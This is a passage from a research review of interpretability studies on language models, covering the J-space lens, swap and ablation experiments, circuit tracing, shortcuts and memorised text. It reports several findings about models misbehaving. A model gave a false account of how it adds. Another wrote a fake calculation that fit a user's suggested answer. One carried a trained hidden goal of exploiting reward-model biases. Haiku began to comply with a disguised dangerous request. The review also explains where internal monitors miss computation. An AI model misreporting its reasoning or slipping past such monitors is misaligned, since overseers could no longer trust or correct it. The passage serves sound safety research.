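$$h \approx \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad |S| \leq k, \quad a_i \geq 0$$

$k$ is usually set to 25 or less, because about 25 vectors are active at a typical position in the middle layers. The J-space is the set of all points that such combinations can produce. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder is its non-J-space component.

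The name "J-space" has misled some readers, because the J-space is not a linear subspace. A linear subspace contains the sum of any two of its members, but adding two combinations of 25 vectors can give one that needs 50. A subspace also contains the negative of each member, but the J-space doesn't allow negative weights. Dehaene and Naccache stress that it is "not even a linear subspace" and that its directions use the same units that carry all the model's other information. Without the limits on number and sign, combinations of the lens vectors could typically produce any activation.

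The dispute matters because "outside the J-space" does not refer to a separate part of the network. A computation might lie outside the J-space because the model cannot report what it is doing, or because the model uses a reportable concept that no small set of single tokens expresses well.

The main test of whether a concept does any work is the coordinate swap. Let $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ contain the lens vectors of the concept that is present and of its replacement. The researchers measure how much of each vector the activation contains, as $c = V^\dagger h$, where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then exchange the two amounts:

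$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The function $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. If an activation contains five units of "spider" and one of "ant", the swap removes four units of "spider" and adds four of "ant". Everything outside the plane of the two vectors stays the same, including any other representation of the spider.

### Reports and silent reasoning

In a simple test of reporting, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens readings just before the answer. After the researchers swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model named rugby. This result is partly expected, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's words.

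In a stricter test, Gurnee and colleagues checked whether other parts of the same concept's representation could change the report equally well. They recorded the activation after a request to talk about a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a J-space component, built from 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. The researchers then scaled both parts to the same size and used each for a swap. The new concept moved into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the J-space component and in 5% with the remainder.

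Even that 5% depended on the J-space. The effect vanished when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, which prevented later layers from writing the new concept back into them.

The same method can test reasoning that the model never writes down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model first has to identify the animal. "Spider" appeared in the readings although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the model's representation of "spider" for that of "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6.

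Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 such two-hop questions, which take two steps to answer. The swap made the new answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that later layers used the animal to work out the answer. If the "ant" vector already contained some of the answer "6", so that swapping the animals changed the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

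The researchers also built representations of the hidden concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. The J-space component explained roughly 10–15% of the variance of these representations. Across 90 questions, swapping that component changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the J-space coordinates were held fixed, swapping the remainder succeeded in 6% of trials. The model's reasoning therefore depended mainly on the J-space component, even though most of the information about the hidden concept lay outside it.

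A single reportable representation can also serve several purposes. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model answered different prompts with China's capital, language and continent. In the full test, which covered four types of concept, 76 of 192 swaps produced the predicted answer. Swaps of countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps of number words never worked at normal strength. These failures make the automatic tasks harder to interpret. The main result there is that a swap changes nothing, which could also happen if the swap itself failed.

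### Tasks that did not follow the swap

The first set of automatic tasks used eight short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For each passage, the researchers asked the model to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the text, or say whether the text changed language partway through. They replaced the language's lens vector with another language's at every token of the question.

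Swapping Spanish for French changed which language the model named but not which language it used to continue the passage. The swap also changed the model's inferences. Asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It also gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for hello, and the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. But it still noticed a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones. Across the eight passages, the swap changed the model's reports and inferences almost every time, but largely didn't affect how it continued the passage or whether it noticed the inserted sentence.

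"Spanish" appeared in the readings at similar rates in all four tasks, including the two in which it had no apparent effect. A monitor might therefore detect a relevant word even when a harmful act is automatic, but a second experiment showed that such detection is unreliable.

This experiment used 11 passages with lines of roughly equal length. To continue such a passage in the same format, a model has to track how many characters it has written and break the line at the right point. In one passage, the model broke the line at about the right column, but no numbers appeared among the top lens readings. Swapping every count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties did not move the line break.

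When the researchers instead asked for the line's length, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered 46, which the same swap changed to 65. They also asked for the first letter of the count, which requires the model to use the number without stating it. Numbers then appeared at more positions, and the swap changed the answer from F, for "forty", to S, for "sixty". The other passages followed the same pattern.

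| Task | Concept in the lens readings? | Did the result follow the swap? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | Almost always |
| Name an author, greeting or currency | Yes | Almost always |
| Continue the passage | Yes | Rarely |
| Notice a sentence in another language | Yes | Rarely |
| State the length of a line | Yes | Reliably |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes, at the most positions | Reliably |
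| Break the line at the right width | Almost never | No |

In the language test, the researchers swapped the concept only in the question, so the model could still draw on the unaltered Spanish passage through attention. It could also do so when naming the language, yet the swap worked in that task. The results therefore show that naming the language and continuing the text used different information, but not that continuing a text never depends on a reportable representation of its language.

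In the line-break test, the swap covered every position, but if neither number is strongly present, exchanging their coordinates barely alters the activation, so we would expect the line break to stay the same. The more important evidence is that the model placed the break correctly with no visible count. The questions served as a control, since the lens could find the count and the swap could change it when the model had to report it.

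Further tests support the idea that a model can use a property without representing its name. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to detect properties such as verb tense, and removed each probe's J-space component. A past-tense sentence moved the tense probe's reading by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens ranking. Conversely, when the researchers told the model to imagine that a JavaScript function was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens readings, but the reading of the probe for Python code hardly moved. A monitor of reportable representations may therefore detect the name of a property that the text lacks, or miss a property that the model is using.

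### Removing the strongest directions

Swaps test one concept at a time. To test the J-space more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token position, over a narrow, medium or wide band of layers. They left in place the vectors for tokens the model was already likely to produce next, so that the ablation would affect the model's reasoning more than its choice of words.

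Of the 14 tasks tested on Sonnet 4.5, several were almost unaffected even when the band was widest. These included answering multiple-choice exam questions, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, classifying sentiment, and finding an answer in a supplied passage. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero. Scores on translation, summarisation, analogies, code-breaking, trivia questions and sonnet writing fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact.

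This division does not match the everyday distinction between easy and hard tasks. The model did worse at translation, which feels automatic to a fluent bilingual, and at recalling trivia facts, which takes no obvious reasoning. Many of the tasks it could still do well supply the possible answers, as options to choose from or text to copy, while many of those it did worse at require it to produce its own answer. A disturbance may also have more chances to cause errors in free-form writing. The battery therefore does not show which feature of a task makes it depend on the J-space.

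The ablation reduced scores on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the text held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have kept in the J-space. If so, monitors of the chain of thought and of the J-space would tend to cover the same kind of reasoning, and both could miss computation that needs neither the chain of thought nor the J-space.

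The researchers found similar selectivity when they removed parts of the network instead of directions. Attention consists of many units called heads, each of which copies particular information between positions. The researchers switched off the 1% of heads in the middle layers that were best at copying J-lens vectors. The model then reported a concept planted in its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%. Its most likely next token changed at 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% when they switched off the same number of random heads. Most next-token predictions can therefore stay the same when the model has largely lost the ability to report a planted concept.

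### What an unchanged result can prove

Automatic computation is only one possible explanation when a swap or an ablation changes nothing. The intervention may also have been too weak. In the 192-swap test, swaps succeeded least often when the original concept was weakly present in the readings, and doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes from 76 to 101. Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures with number words. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in the J-space in a form that the vectors for number tokens do not match. By the definition used here, the first would be automatic computation and the second would be a measurement failure.

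*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Neel Nanda, 2026) gives a reason to expect such failures. Nanda leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and wrote the review at Anthropic's invitation. A lens vector is an average over ordinary text, so it can only approximate the direction a model uses, and removing it removes only part of the concept. Nanda expects this error to matter more when researchers intervene on a model than when they only read its representations.

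The model may also have a second route to the same result. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) show why ablation cannot determine what a communication channel does. They built small networks whose modules answer questions by exchanging messages. To answer "Where is the football?", one module looks up who holds the ball, and another has each person's location. If cutting the channel between them makes the network fail, the answer depended on the channel, but the failure doesn't show what the message contained. It could have been the holder's name, which the second module used to look up the place, or the place itself, which the second module passed on.

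He and Wu separate these possibilities by transplanting a message from a different situation. Originally, Jeff has the football in the room and Bill is in the hospital. In the other situation, Bill has the football in the kitchen. After the researchers transplant the second situation's message into the first, the network should give one of three answers:

- "Room" if the second module ignores the message.
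- "Kitchen" if it passes on an answer computed elsewhere.
- "Hospital" if it takes Bill's name from the message and looks up Bill's location in its own memory.

In the main networks, which have 6.9 million parameters each, the transplant produced the third kind of answer in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without it. Of two other networks that differed only in their training data, one passed on finished answers and the other combined the message with its own knowledge, but ablation and an ordinary swap gave the same results for both. In another design, the modules had a second route for exchanging information. Cutting the main channel then had almost no effect, even though the transplant showed that the network was using that channel.

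The ablation of the J-space has both of these limits. Two-hop accuracy collapsed, which shows that the answers depend on information in the lens directions, but not where in the network the model combines it. Sentiment classification survived, but the J-space may still normally play a part in it, since another route might have taken over after the ablation. This matters for a safety monitor because a behaviour with a backup route would pass the test for automatic computation even though it left a causally active trace in the J-space whenever the model ran normally.

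The swaps are more informative. After the "spider" swap, the answer 6 combined the new animal with the original prompt's question about legs, much like the "hospital" answer. The "China" swap produced a different correct answer to each question, so a vector that carried only finished answers would have had to carry all of them. These results are good evidence that other parts of the network use the J-space as an input, but they do not help explain the tasks in which the swap had no effect.

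The samples for those tasks were also small. If a swap changes none of eight independent continuations, the true rate of change could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. For 11 line breaks, the limit is 24%. The difference from the reporting tasks is sharp enough that it is unlikely to be chance, but we cannot tell from these experiments how often a routine task depends on a reportable representation.

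The argument could also be circular. If a computation counts as automatic because it doesn't depend on reportable representations, then automatic tasks bypass the J-space by definition. The empirical finding is that some tasks bypass it, and that several of these, such as continuing a text or wrapping a line, are ones people would also call automatic. This match is partly a result of selection, because the researchers picked tasks for which the distinction seemed clear.

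Dehaene and Naccache accept the comparison with people more readily. They see in the results the division of labour they had documented in the human brain. They were particularly struck that the line count entered the J-space only when a question required it. But they wanted stronger evidence that concepts enter the J-space in an all-or-nothing way, as they do the brain's workspace. Gurnee and colleagues found some in later tests. When inputs mixed the representations of two countries, early layers reflected the mixture, while the middle layers represented one country or the other.

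### Replications on open models

Nanda's team replicated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They built their lens from 25 passages instead of 1,000, which was reasonable because Gurnee and colleagues had found that ten were enough to beat the older lenses. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The lens recovered hidden steps in problems about other languages and spelling mistakes, and the model could to some extent hold a concept in mind when asked.

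The rhyme planning and arithmetic results did not replicate in Qwen. Nanda thinks this could be due to mistakes in the replication or to the model's weaker abilities.

On two-hop questions, swapping the hidden step had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better, as one would expect if the model did not reason in two steps. A model might represent "France" and "Paris" as a shared idea of Frenchness plus a marker for "country" or "capital", so that changing one would also change the other. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to rule this out, and finds the evidence from Claude more convincing because swaps of the hidden step took effect earlier there.

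Nanda concludes that models have a working memory for intermediate results, that the lens gives an imperfect view of it, and that models do not always use it. However, the replications listed in the review do not include the language and line-break experiments, which are the main evidence for automatic computation.

Other researchers can now run these tests. Anthropic released an implementation of the method, and *JLence*, an independent reimplementation for small Qwen and Gemma models, includes scripts for the Spanish-to-French swap and the J-space ablation. Small models may be a poor guide to larger ones, though, because Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether small models have an equally rich workspace, a less reliable one, or none.

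### Reading more than single words

The standard lens's easiest weakness to demonstrate is its restriction to single tokens. "Photosynthesis" spans several tokens in Claude's vocabulary, so the lens shows only the fragment "phot". Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases such as "what does it mean", and Nanda's team found that these tokens appeared in the readings when the model processed an ambiguous sentence. English-language models may represent the same idea, but a lens limited to single English tokens could not show it.

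Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens to deal with longer words. They had Claude write passages for which a given word $w$ was the natural next word, then averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages. At each layer, the word's vector is

$$t_w = (C + \lambda I)^{-1}(m_w - m)$$

where $m_w$ is the average for the word, $m$ is the average across words, $C$ is the covariance of the activations and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The formula finds the direction that best separates contexts in which the model is about to say the word from those in which it is not.

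The template lens identified "photosynthesis" as a hidden step. When the researchers asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and swapped the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the answer changed from Russian to German. Swapping the first tokens of the names had not produced this change. On a larger set of questions, the standard lens performed much worse on longer hidden words, while the template lens performed about equally well at every length.

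The template lens reduces the risk of mistaking the use of such a concept for automatic computation. But it covers only words that researchers list in advance, about 12,700 in this case, and like the tuned lens it sometimes skips to the answer. A more compute-intensive version, the oracle lens, uses additional models trained to describe an activation in short phrases. After the researchers rescaled the activations to even out differences between directions, these phrases accounted for 31% of the variation on average.

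Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens favours directions along which a small change grows strongly and coherently as the computation proceeds. They take no position on whether these directions form a global workspace. Their result fits the way the lens averages over contexts, which would largely remove a direction that has a strong effect in only one rare situation, or opposite effects in different situations. The lens could therefore miss a bad habit that only one kind of task triggers.

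*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) proposes a different refinement, a lens that keeps only the strongest effects between pairs of positions and treats the rest as noise. Most of the strength of the Jacobians lies in a small share of these pairs, which are each position paired with itself and pairs involving a few special positions. Discarding the weak effects might give cleaner readings of the concepts that the standard lens already finds, but it is unlikely to reveal computations that never had a strong effect on the model's words.

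### Why some tasks bypass the J-space

The models tended to use the J-space when they had to pass an intermediate result to whichever operation the context required. Gurnee and colleagues cannot yet predict from this pattern whether a given task will involve the J-space.

Nanda's account of working memory may explain the difference. If many circuits produce the concept "basketball" and many others use it, they need to represent it in the same way. But if one circuit produces the concept and only one other reads it, the two can use a direction that other circuits don't. The lens is unlikely to find such a direction, because the direction would seldom affect the model's words in other contexts.

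Heavy training on a narrow behaviour could create a private connection of this kind between a cue and a response. This is a plausible mechanism for the strong form of the hypothesis, but these experiments do not test it because they compared different tasks in finished models. To show that practice makes a behaviour automatic, researchers would have to follow one behaviour through training and find that it depended on the J-space at first but not later.

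One experiment suggests that the J-space can be more important for restraint than for action. Following a test that Dehaene and Naccache proposed, Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied a concept without naming it. For example, a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implied France. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. When they removed the "France" vector from the early part of the middle layers, the model could still name France. But when asked to name a different country, it became about five times as likely to say "France". Removing the vector for another concept of the same type had a much smaller effect.

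The model thus needed the reportable representation to hold back an obvious answer but not to give it. Unsafe defaults in code could work the same way. The surrounding text would suggest the unsafe line, and only an active thought about security would stop the model from writing it. If so, a monitor might do better to check whether security concepts are missing where they should appear than to look for signs of bad intent.

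None of the automatic tasks in these experiments was harmful, so the exposed signing key still needs its own test. Researchers could remove the model's representations of secrets and attackers while it writes the line. They would also have to ask the model whether the line is safe and show that the same removal changes its answer, as swapping the line count did. Otherwise, an unchanged line could mean that the removal had failed. They would need vectors for phrases such as "hard-coded secret", which no single token expresses, and a transplant test like He and Wu's to check for a second route.

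## Circuit studies: shortcuts, parallel pathways and memorised text

Researchers can show that a result does not depend on a reportable representation by swapping or removing it, but this does not reveal how the network computes the result. To find out, they trace circuits, which are connected parts of a network that together carry out a task. They have found that models often reach an answer by several routes at once, and that a model's account of its own method can be wrong.

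### How circuit tracing works

Each transformer layer contains attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position with many units called neurons. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for the MLPs that reproduces their outputs with a larger set of units called features, few of which are active at once. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or a number ending in 6.

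For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature pushes later features and the output. The link from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection on that prompt. Removing the weaker parts typically leaves a tenth of the features and links' endpoints, and costs about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains.

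The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen features in the original and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. The largest substitute for a small 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers add corrections that make the substitute's output match the original's, but nobody can interpret them. The method also holds attention fixed, so it shows what information moved between positions but not why.

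A trace that survives such a test is good evidence that a mechanism exists and affects the output, but it cannot show that nothing else contributed or how common the mechanism is. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published a selection of the successes. Neuronpedia presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

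### How a model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. Its features for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" activate a feature for "a sum near 92". Another path computes the last digit exactly. Its feature for "6 plus 9" acts like an entry in a memorised addition table and activates a feature for "a sum ending in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer. A more detailed graph by Ameisen and colleagues splits the size estimate into a low-precision path and a moderate-precision path.

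The table entries follow from how features work. A feature sums the contributions of its inputs and becomes active if the total is positive. If it reads the two numbers directly, its total has the form $f(x, y) = p(x) + q(y)$, so

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, which the table entries provide.

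Interventions confirmed that the paths are largely separate. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right size but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1, then added the tens". This is the method schools teach, but when the researchers traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and nothing in training required those explanations to match how it adds.

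Every step in this explanation is valid and it leads to the right answer, so a monitor would have no reason to doubt it. If a model gave an equally conventional account of an insecure or biased decision, a reviewer could not detect the error from the text alone. Roitman recounts similar mistakes by people in early dual-process experiments, where participants often invented reasons for choices that an automatic process had driven.

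The false explanation does not prove that the model was unable to report its method, because the researchers asked only one brief question and did not ask whether it had estimated the sum. In a later Claude model, Gurnee and colleagues found the intermediate totals of a longer calculation in the lens readings. A model may therefore be able to report the result of each addition even if it cannot report how it added.

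A misleading account can also come from several purposeful steps. In another test, Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model could not calculate the cosine, so it divided 4 by 5 internally and wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4 or for division by 5 moved its output away from 0.8. A monitor that could read those features might have caught the deception, but the habit of adding by size and last digit has no deceptive step to catch.

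Research before 2025 had already suggested that models add by combining many simple rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) replaced parts of a model's activity with activity from a different sum to find which parts affected the answer. In Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the circuit they found accounted for 96% of performance on basic arithmetic. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce correct answers.

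Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron raises the scores of all answers between 150 and 180, while others respond to different patterns in the numbers. The correct answer, 158, gets the highest score because several neurons each raise it slightly. The researchers classified 91% of the most important neurons as following rules of this kind. They called the model's method a "bag of heuristics", because it is neither a general algorithm nor a memorised list of sums.

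They also found that these rules explained most of the model's arithmetic from early in training. The model seems to have used a collection of heuristics all along, which counts slightly against the analogy with human practice.

Some models may use carries when they add numbers. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes probes trained to read the carry from a model's activations as the model writes each digit of a sum. It attributes most wrong digits to carry errors. A digit that is one too low suggests a missed carry, and a digit that is one too high suggests an extra carry. However, a probe can detect information that the model does not use.

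### Shortcuts in two-step questions

A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the right answer and that a model uses instead of the computation the task's designers intended. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984 and then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But it may answer "United States" because it has often seen her name beside those words, or because the United States is a frequent answer to questions about countries.

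The researchers judged that models could use such shortcuts on 85% of the questions in an earlier test set. They built a new set of 7,232 questions, excluding any whose subject and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. They scored each model only on questions where it knew both separate facts. The best models of 2024 answered about 80% correctly when the middle step was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

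The ability to reason in two steps without writing them out still appears late in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. None reliably did better than chance (one in three) on one of the simplest possible two-step questions. The swap experiments on Claude suggest that more capable models have this skill.

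A model that can reason in two steps does not always do so. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used the logit lens on Llama 3 3B to look for the middle step in questions the model answered correctly. When the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared before the answer. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the lens usually showed no sign of the director. Across types of task, accuracy was only weakly related to whether the middle step appeared ($r^2 = 0.22$).

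The direct route was more common when a simple geometric translation linked the input vectors to the answer vectors. In such cases, a monitor that searched for the director's name would find nothing, even though the model could identify the director. But some of the steps that seem to be missing may have occurred without being detected. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with another decoding method and with interventions, but Gurnee and colleagues later found that the Jacobian lens detects hidden steps more reliably than the logit lens.

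A model can also reason through an intermediate step and use a shortcut at the same time. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento, which shows that the intermediate step affected the answer. But the graph also contained direct links from Dallas to Austin, so that step was not the only cause. Lindsey and colleagues found similar parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt they studied.

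Concepts may not become readable in the order of the reasoning either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports tests in which the final answer became readable in Llama 3 at an earlier layer, on average, than the steps that should lead to it. The model could be associating the question directly with the answer, but it doesn't necessarily first use a concept at the layer where a decoder can first read it.

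Training can also strengthen the middle step. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on invented facts and some two-step combinations of them. The models first memorised the combinations. With more training, they began to answer new ones, as their representation of the middle entity became the same whichever fact had led to it. The researchers confirmed this by transplanting the representation between questions. In this experiment, further training replaced memorised answers with a reusable intermediate step, which is the reverse of forming a habit.

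The models could recall the second fact on its own, but they still failed whenever it had never served as a second step in training. A similar gap between recalling a fact and using it in a longer computation might explain why coding agents find flaws on review that they did not avoid while writing, although nobody has traced that behaviour.

### A rewarded habit beside a hidden goal

One circuit study bears directly on whether reinforcement can create a route that bypasses a goal. Marks and colleagues had trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score responses during training. They trained it on documents describing these biases, trained it to act on some of them, and penalised it for mentioning them.

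One bias the model practised was a preference for chocolate in recipes. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the best ingredient to put in soup, it answered "Chocolate". Features representing reward-model biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, contributed more strongly and did so directly. The researchers concluded that training had hardwired a bias towards chocolate as well as strengthening the general goal.

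The goal features mattered more for a behaviour that training had never directly rewarded. The model often added an unrequested verse about its own poem because the documents listed this as another bias. Suppressing the goal features reduced the probability of it starting such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

This fits the idea that practice can give a behaviour its own pathway, but the chocolate habit was not fully independent of the goal. Pushing the goal features to negative values changed the answer to "vegetables". This intervention is stronger than removing the features, so it does not show how much the model normally relied on them. Like the J-space experiments, the study did not follow one behaviour through training.

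The main goal feature was active in all 100 test conversations, so a monitor of the goal features would have shown that something was wrong with the model, but not which answers the goal had influenced.

### Memorised text and the curvature of the loss

A model has memorised a passage from its training data if it can reproduce the rest word for word when given the beginning. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the weights responsible for memorisation in OLMo-2 7B, whose training data are public. They counted a passage of web text as memorised if, given its first 64 tokens, the model could reproduce the next 48 exactly.

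The method uses the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The loss has high curvature in a given direction if it rises sharply when the weights move that way. Changing a mechanism that many texts share damages predictions for all of them, so the average curvature in that direction is high. Each memorised passage is also sensitive to certain weight changes, but these differ between passages. The loss therefore looks almost flat in the directions used for recitation when it is averaged over about 20 million tokens.

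Calculating the full curvature of a large model is impractical, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix $W$, it is

$$F_W \approx G \otimes A, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top], \quad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$$

where $a$ is the vector entering the matrix and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at its output. The eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$ and $v_j$ of $A$ divide $W$ into components

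$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$$

Each component has an estimated curvature $\lambda_i \mu_j$, the product of the two eigenvalues. The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to account for 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25.

| Ability | Share of the original score after the edit |
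|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

After the edit, the model recited 3.4% of the memorised web passages exactly, down from 99.9%. For famous historical quotations, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier method, which learns from examples of text to forget, left 60.0% of the quotations intact. The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 19.0 to 22.8.

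The researchers also tested image classifiers, for which they could control what the models memorised. They gave 10% of the training images random labels, which a model can learn only by memorising them. After a similar edit, the model gave the random label to 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the correct label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%.

The edit damaged the model's arithmetic. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original up to the sum 20 + 80 + 160, then gave 220 instead of 260. The written plan was correct both times, and the error came from a calculation that the text does not describe. The edit also reduced accuracy on rare facts more than on common ones. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed.

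Few texts depend on a component with low curvature, but such a component doesn't necessarily store memorised text. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that arithmetic might rely on a precise mechanism that models seldom use. They also expect that further training could restore deleted passages.

Curvature cannot yet identify individual recitations either. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) tested a related measure on image generators. The measure could detect a model's transition to memorisation, but not how often the model had copied a particular image.

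Memorised knowledge can still pass through reportable representations. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space directions from Claude, the model did much worse on trivia questions but could still find answers in a supplied passage. The curvature edit produced a similar difference in OLMo-2. A fact may therefore be stored in narrowly used weights but still become reportable when the model retrieves it. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different models and interventions.

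### Harms that fit these mechanisms

A model can cause harm by reciting memorised text without any plan to do so, because it need not represent the text as private or copyrighted. Merullo and colleagues cite evidence that a surprisingly large share of ordinary chatbot conversations cont ​ain substantial verbatim recitation, and they note the consequences for copyright and privacy. Comparing outputs with the training data could catch exact copies without reading the model's deliberation.

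Insecure code can spread by copying too, as Sun and colleagues showed, although they did not trace the circuit behind it.

Stereotypes could work like the direct link from Dallas to Austin, with a person's group prompting a judgement before the model considers any relevant facts. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) describes earlier findings that language models show harmful implicit biases despite doing well on explicit tests of bias. Models can also make biased decisions without mentioning the bias in their reasoning text. Neither result establishes the mechanism, since a model might instead reason silently about a person's group.

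Lindsey and colleagues traced one harmful response, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku began to comply with a disguised request for dangerous instructions. The model assembled the key word piece by piece without combining the pieces into a representation of its meaning, so it did not detect the danger. According to the graphs, its next words came mainly from copying and grammar. When the researchers artificially activated a feature for the dangerous request, the model could refuse immediately.

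This is the best support in these studies for the weak form of the hypothesis, because low-level processing started a harmful response without any sign of bad intent. It is not a full demonstration, because the method could not explain why the circuit for refusal stayed mostly inactive, and nobody tested whether the response would still occur with reportable representations removed. Features representing the danger also became strongly active once the model had restated the request. A monitor of internal representations could have raised an alarm at that point, even though the model finished its sentence before refusing.

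### Several routes, but not clearly two systems

Circuit studies give only some support for a sharp division between System 1, as shortcuts and recitation, and System 2, as multi-step reasoning. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the middle step was either clearly present or almost absent in 82% of their examples, which suggests a sharp division. The results of the curvature edit look more like a continuum, with tasks ranging from recitation to logical reasoning. These findings are compatible because the first concerns whether a middle step is present, and the second concerns how many texts share a component.

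Haiku's direct link from Dallas to Austin and its path through Texas ran in the same forward pass, and both contributed to the answer. The routes therefore do not behave like two systems that take turns, and speed cannot distinguish them. Roitman describes a similar objection to dual-process theory from the psychologists Keren and Schul, who pointed out that a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic.

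Using a shortcut also doesn't make a computation impossible to report. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes models trained to give explanations that match the results of interpretability experiments. The models appeared to draw on privileged access to their own internal mechanisms. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports that changes inside a model can directly cause it to report them, and identifies components that control whether it does. Haiku might therefore have described its addition falsely because it wasn't trained to describe itself accurately, although neither paper shows that a model can learn to report every shortcut.

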